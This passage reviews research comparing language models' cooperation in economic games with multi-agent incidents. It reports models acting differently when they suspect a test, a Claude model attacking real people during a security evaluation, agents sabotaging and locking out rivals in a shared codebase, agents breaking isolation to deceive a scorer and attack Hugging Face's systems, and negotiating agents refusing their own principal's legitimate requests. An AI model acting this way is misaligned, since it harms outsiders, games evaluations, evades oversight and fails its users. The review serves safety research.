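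The gap between Anthropic's models may be partly due to differences in their opponents. The Sonnet and Opus models played only against fixed scripts, with one trial for each combination, while the Haiku models also played against other language models.

The scripts also matter for the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate started near 100% and ended at 56.9%, which Affonso takes as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake. But across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one had defected. If it responded the same way in round 10, its rate would be 56.9% if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. The 56.9% figure may therefore understate how reliably Opus 4.6 cooperates with a partner that is still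 cooperating.

Models' cooperation rates matched their behavior in some other games better than in others. GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, also scored lowest on trust. In bargaining, however, models that played each other demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, whatever their cooperation rate. None of the 38 games is a contest between two teams. Affonso used neutral letters for the choices but did not run the planned reworded versions at scale, so the differences between developers may also depend on the prompt.

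### When an agent recognizes a test

Levitt and List worried that people behave differently when someone is watching. Language models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and researchers may not always be able to tell when this happens. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

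A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure of how often the suspicion does change its behavior. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a reviewing model judged from internal signals that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

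Without that estimate, the possible error is large. Suppose agents betray a partner in 10% of games, and recognizing the test affects their choice in 43%. If agents betrayed only because they recognized the test, the rate outside a test could be zero. If they instead cooperated in all 43% only because they suspected a test, the rate could be 53%. Classic games may be especially prone to this error, since the PIMMUR audit found that models readily guess the purpose of well-known experiments.

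Models also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators take bad behavior in a test seriously even when the model reasons that nothing is real. An agent that betrays a partner in a game and explains that it was only a game may therefore also betray partners outside games.

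### Three agents in one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in a setting much closer to ordinary work. Three copies of one Claude model each had a computer, and a fourth computer held a program written in Python. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

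The instructions were incompatible, because only one version of the program could be in use. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undermined one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
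- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologized, undid the damage and asked for a human to decide. However, in some of the Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force, quickly locking out the others, and only later reversed the lockout.

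Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games and one of the two most destructive in the codebase. Its habit of returning an opponent's last move could explain both results. A player in a prisoner's dilemma sees exactly what the other player chose, but an agent in the codebase saw only that someone had undone its work. If it took this for an attack and retaliated, the others then had a real attack to answer. Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues similarly argued that people misread each other more easily outside the laboratory.

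The agents may also have fought because yielding in the codebase meant failing at their whole task, whereas a player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma gives up a few points. Researchers could test this explanation against misunderstanding by telling the agents at the start that their colleagues have conflicting instructions. If the fighting mostly stopped, misunderstanding would be the likelier cause.

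The truces also raise the question of whom the agents were loyal to. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favored Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their original instructions. Cooperating with their rivals meant failing the users who had given them their tasks, though a sensible user might have preferred that to an endless conflict.

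### Loyalty to the party an agent represents

Several companies now offer agents that negotiate or make calls on a customer's behalf. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in simulated conversations of this kind. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents.) The agent represents one party, its *principal*, and talks to another party whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example, a seller asks $15,000 for a car and tells the agent to keep the $12,000 minimum secret. The buyer then asks for the lowest acceptable price and threatens to walk away.

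An agent can fail its principal by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that the seller is in a hurry, or refusing the principal's reasonable requests, such as summarizing the seller's own notes. Nine models failed in at most about 20% of cases, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one fell in between. Li and Shi also wrote new situations after training their own models. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred.

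| Models and situations | Refused a legitimate request | Revealed a secret | Revealed the principal's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loyal, original situations | 14% | 12% | 2% |
| Mostly loyal, new situations | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Often failing, original situations | 67% | 3% | 0% |
| Often failing, new situations | 82% | 1% | 0% |

The models that failed most often rarely helped the other side. They were so cautious that they refused requests from their own principal, which is neither free riding nor switching sides. A single disloyalty score would not have shown this, just as a team's total contributions may not show whether its members are free riding or observing a truce.

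The mostly loyal models revealed more secrets in the new situations than in the original ones. Li and Shi had weighted the original set toward ordinary requests from the principal and balanced the new one more evenly, so part of this increase may come from the models having more secrets to protect. Neither better instructions nor further training removed both kinds of failure, and agents that revealed less also refused more.

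### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents in a July 2026 incident did the reverse of free riding. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research co-published in August, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for clues about the scoring.

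The group made progress partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Redwood Research describes agents that volunteered to disable the program they had to work on, knowing that they would almost certainly fail if the experiment did not succeed. Other agents looked for those with little computing budget left and urged them to take part, sometimes with considerable pressure. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent that questioned whether giving up its remaining time was worthwhile, then agreed after others repeatedly encouraged it.

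Many of the agents that appear to have made a sacrifice for their team may have given up little. An agent that takes part in an experiment that ends its run gives up *p*, its chance of passing its task if it looks after only itself. If the task is impossible, or if the agent believes that the scorer will disqualify it anyway, *p* is close to zero. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose. This situation resembles the token contest with the 2 points refunded, where even a selfish member should contribute.

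The willingness to help still needs an explanation, since an agent with nothing to lose could also have done nothing. Sociology researcher Or Rubin, cited by i24NEWS, suggests that the agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable, imitated the many accounts of self-sacrifice in human writing, or been rewarded in training for a group's success. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports OpenAI's view that training agents to work under the direction of others played an important part. If that training rewarded the group's result, the agents would have learned to help the group, as OpenAI Five's heroes did when they shared all their rewards.

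METR's evidence is unusually detailed, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. But the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and about 5% of the agents ran on that model. Redwood Research cautions that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The agents were also not a random sample because, as Anderson points out, they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

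### Comparison with the game results

The incident was an evaluation that got out of control, not ordinary use by customers, so it can only partly substitute for evidence from deployment. Anthropic writes that behavior in real deployments inspired the codebase experiment, but does not report how often that behavior occurred.

| Result in games | Related observation elsewhere | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
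| Some copies of a model fail when they must choose differently | 18 of 30 agents on a software project gave their separate work the same name | Good |
| Teams can reach a truce after costly fighting | Most of the newer Claude models' conflicts ended within two hours, many in a truce | Partial, because these agents could also talk to their rivals |
| Opus 4.6 cooperates more than other models | Opus 4.6 agents escalated their conflict in the codebase | Poor |
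| Members free ride when contributing costs them points | Agents risked their own tasks for a group | Unclear, because many had little to lose |

The agreement about copies is the most convincing because it appears in several tasks. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and could not talk, they flooded it with requests, and in one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117. Sinishaw and colleagues' models also did poorly when crowding a resource hurt everyone.

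Results on persuasion differ between studies. In the Red-Black Game, one agent trained by Hsing and colleagues was often enough to change a team's vote. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Hsing and colleagues had trained their agent to persuade, while Anthropic's agents first had to notice that what they knew was important.

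Tests of single agents can also miss how groups behave. Anderson argues that a group may lack a safety property that each of its members has, and that training agents to cooperate more readily may also make them more likely to collude. In the Hugging Face incident, helping a fellow agent meant working against the people running the evaluation, much as loyalty to one team harms the other in the token contest.

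None of these observations directly tests a prediction from a game. The codebase had three sides with one agent each, the principal's agent had no teammates, and the agents on the message board had no rival team. Nobody knows what payoffs the agents acted on, and in most cases researchers did not vary them. A direct test would change only the feature that a game's prediction depends on. For example, researchers could give agents harmless tasks, randomly vary each agent's chance of finishing its own, and let it choose whether to spend its remaining time on a teammate's task instead. If agents weigh the cost to themselves, those more likely to finish their own tasks should help less often. If their chance of finishing doesn't affect how often they help, payoff tables like those in the token contest would be a poor guide to how they behave at work.
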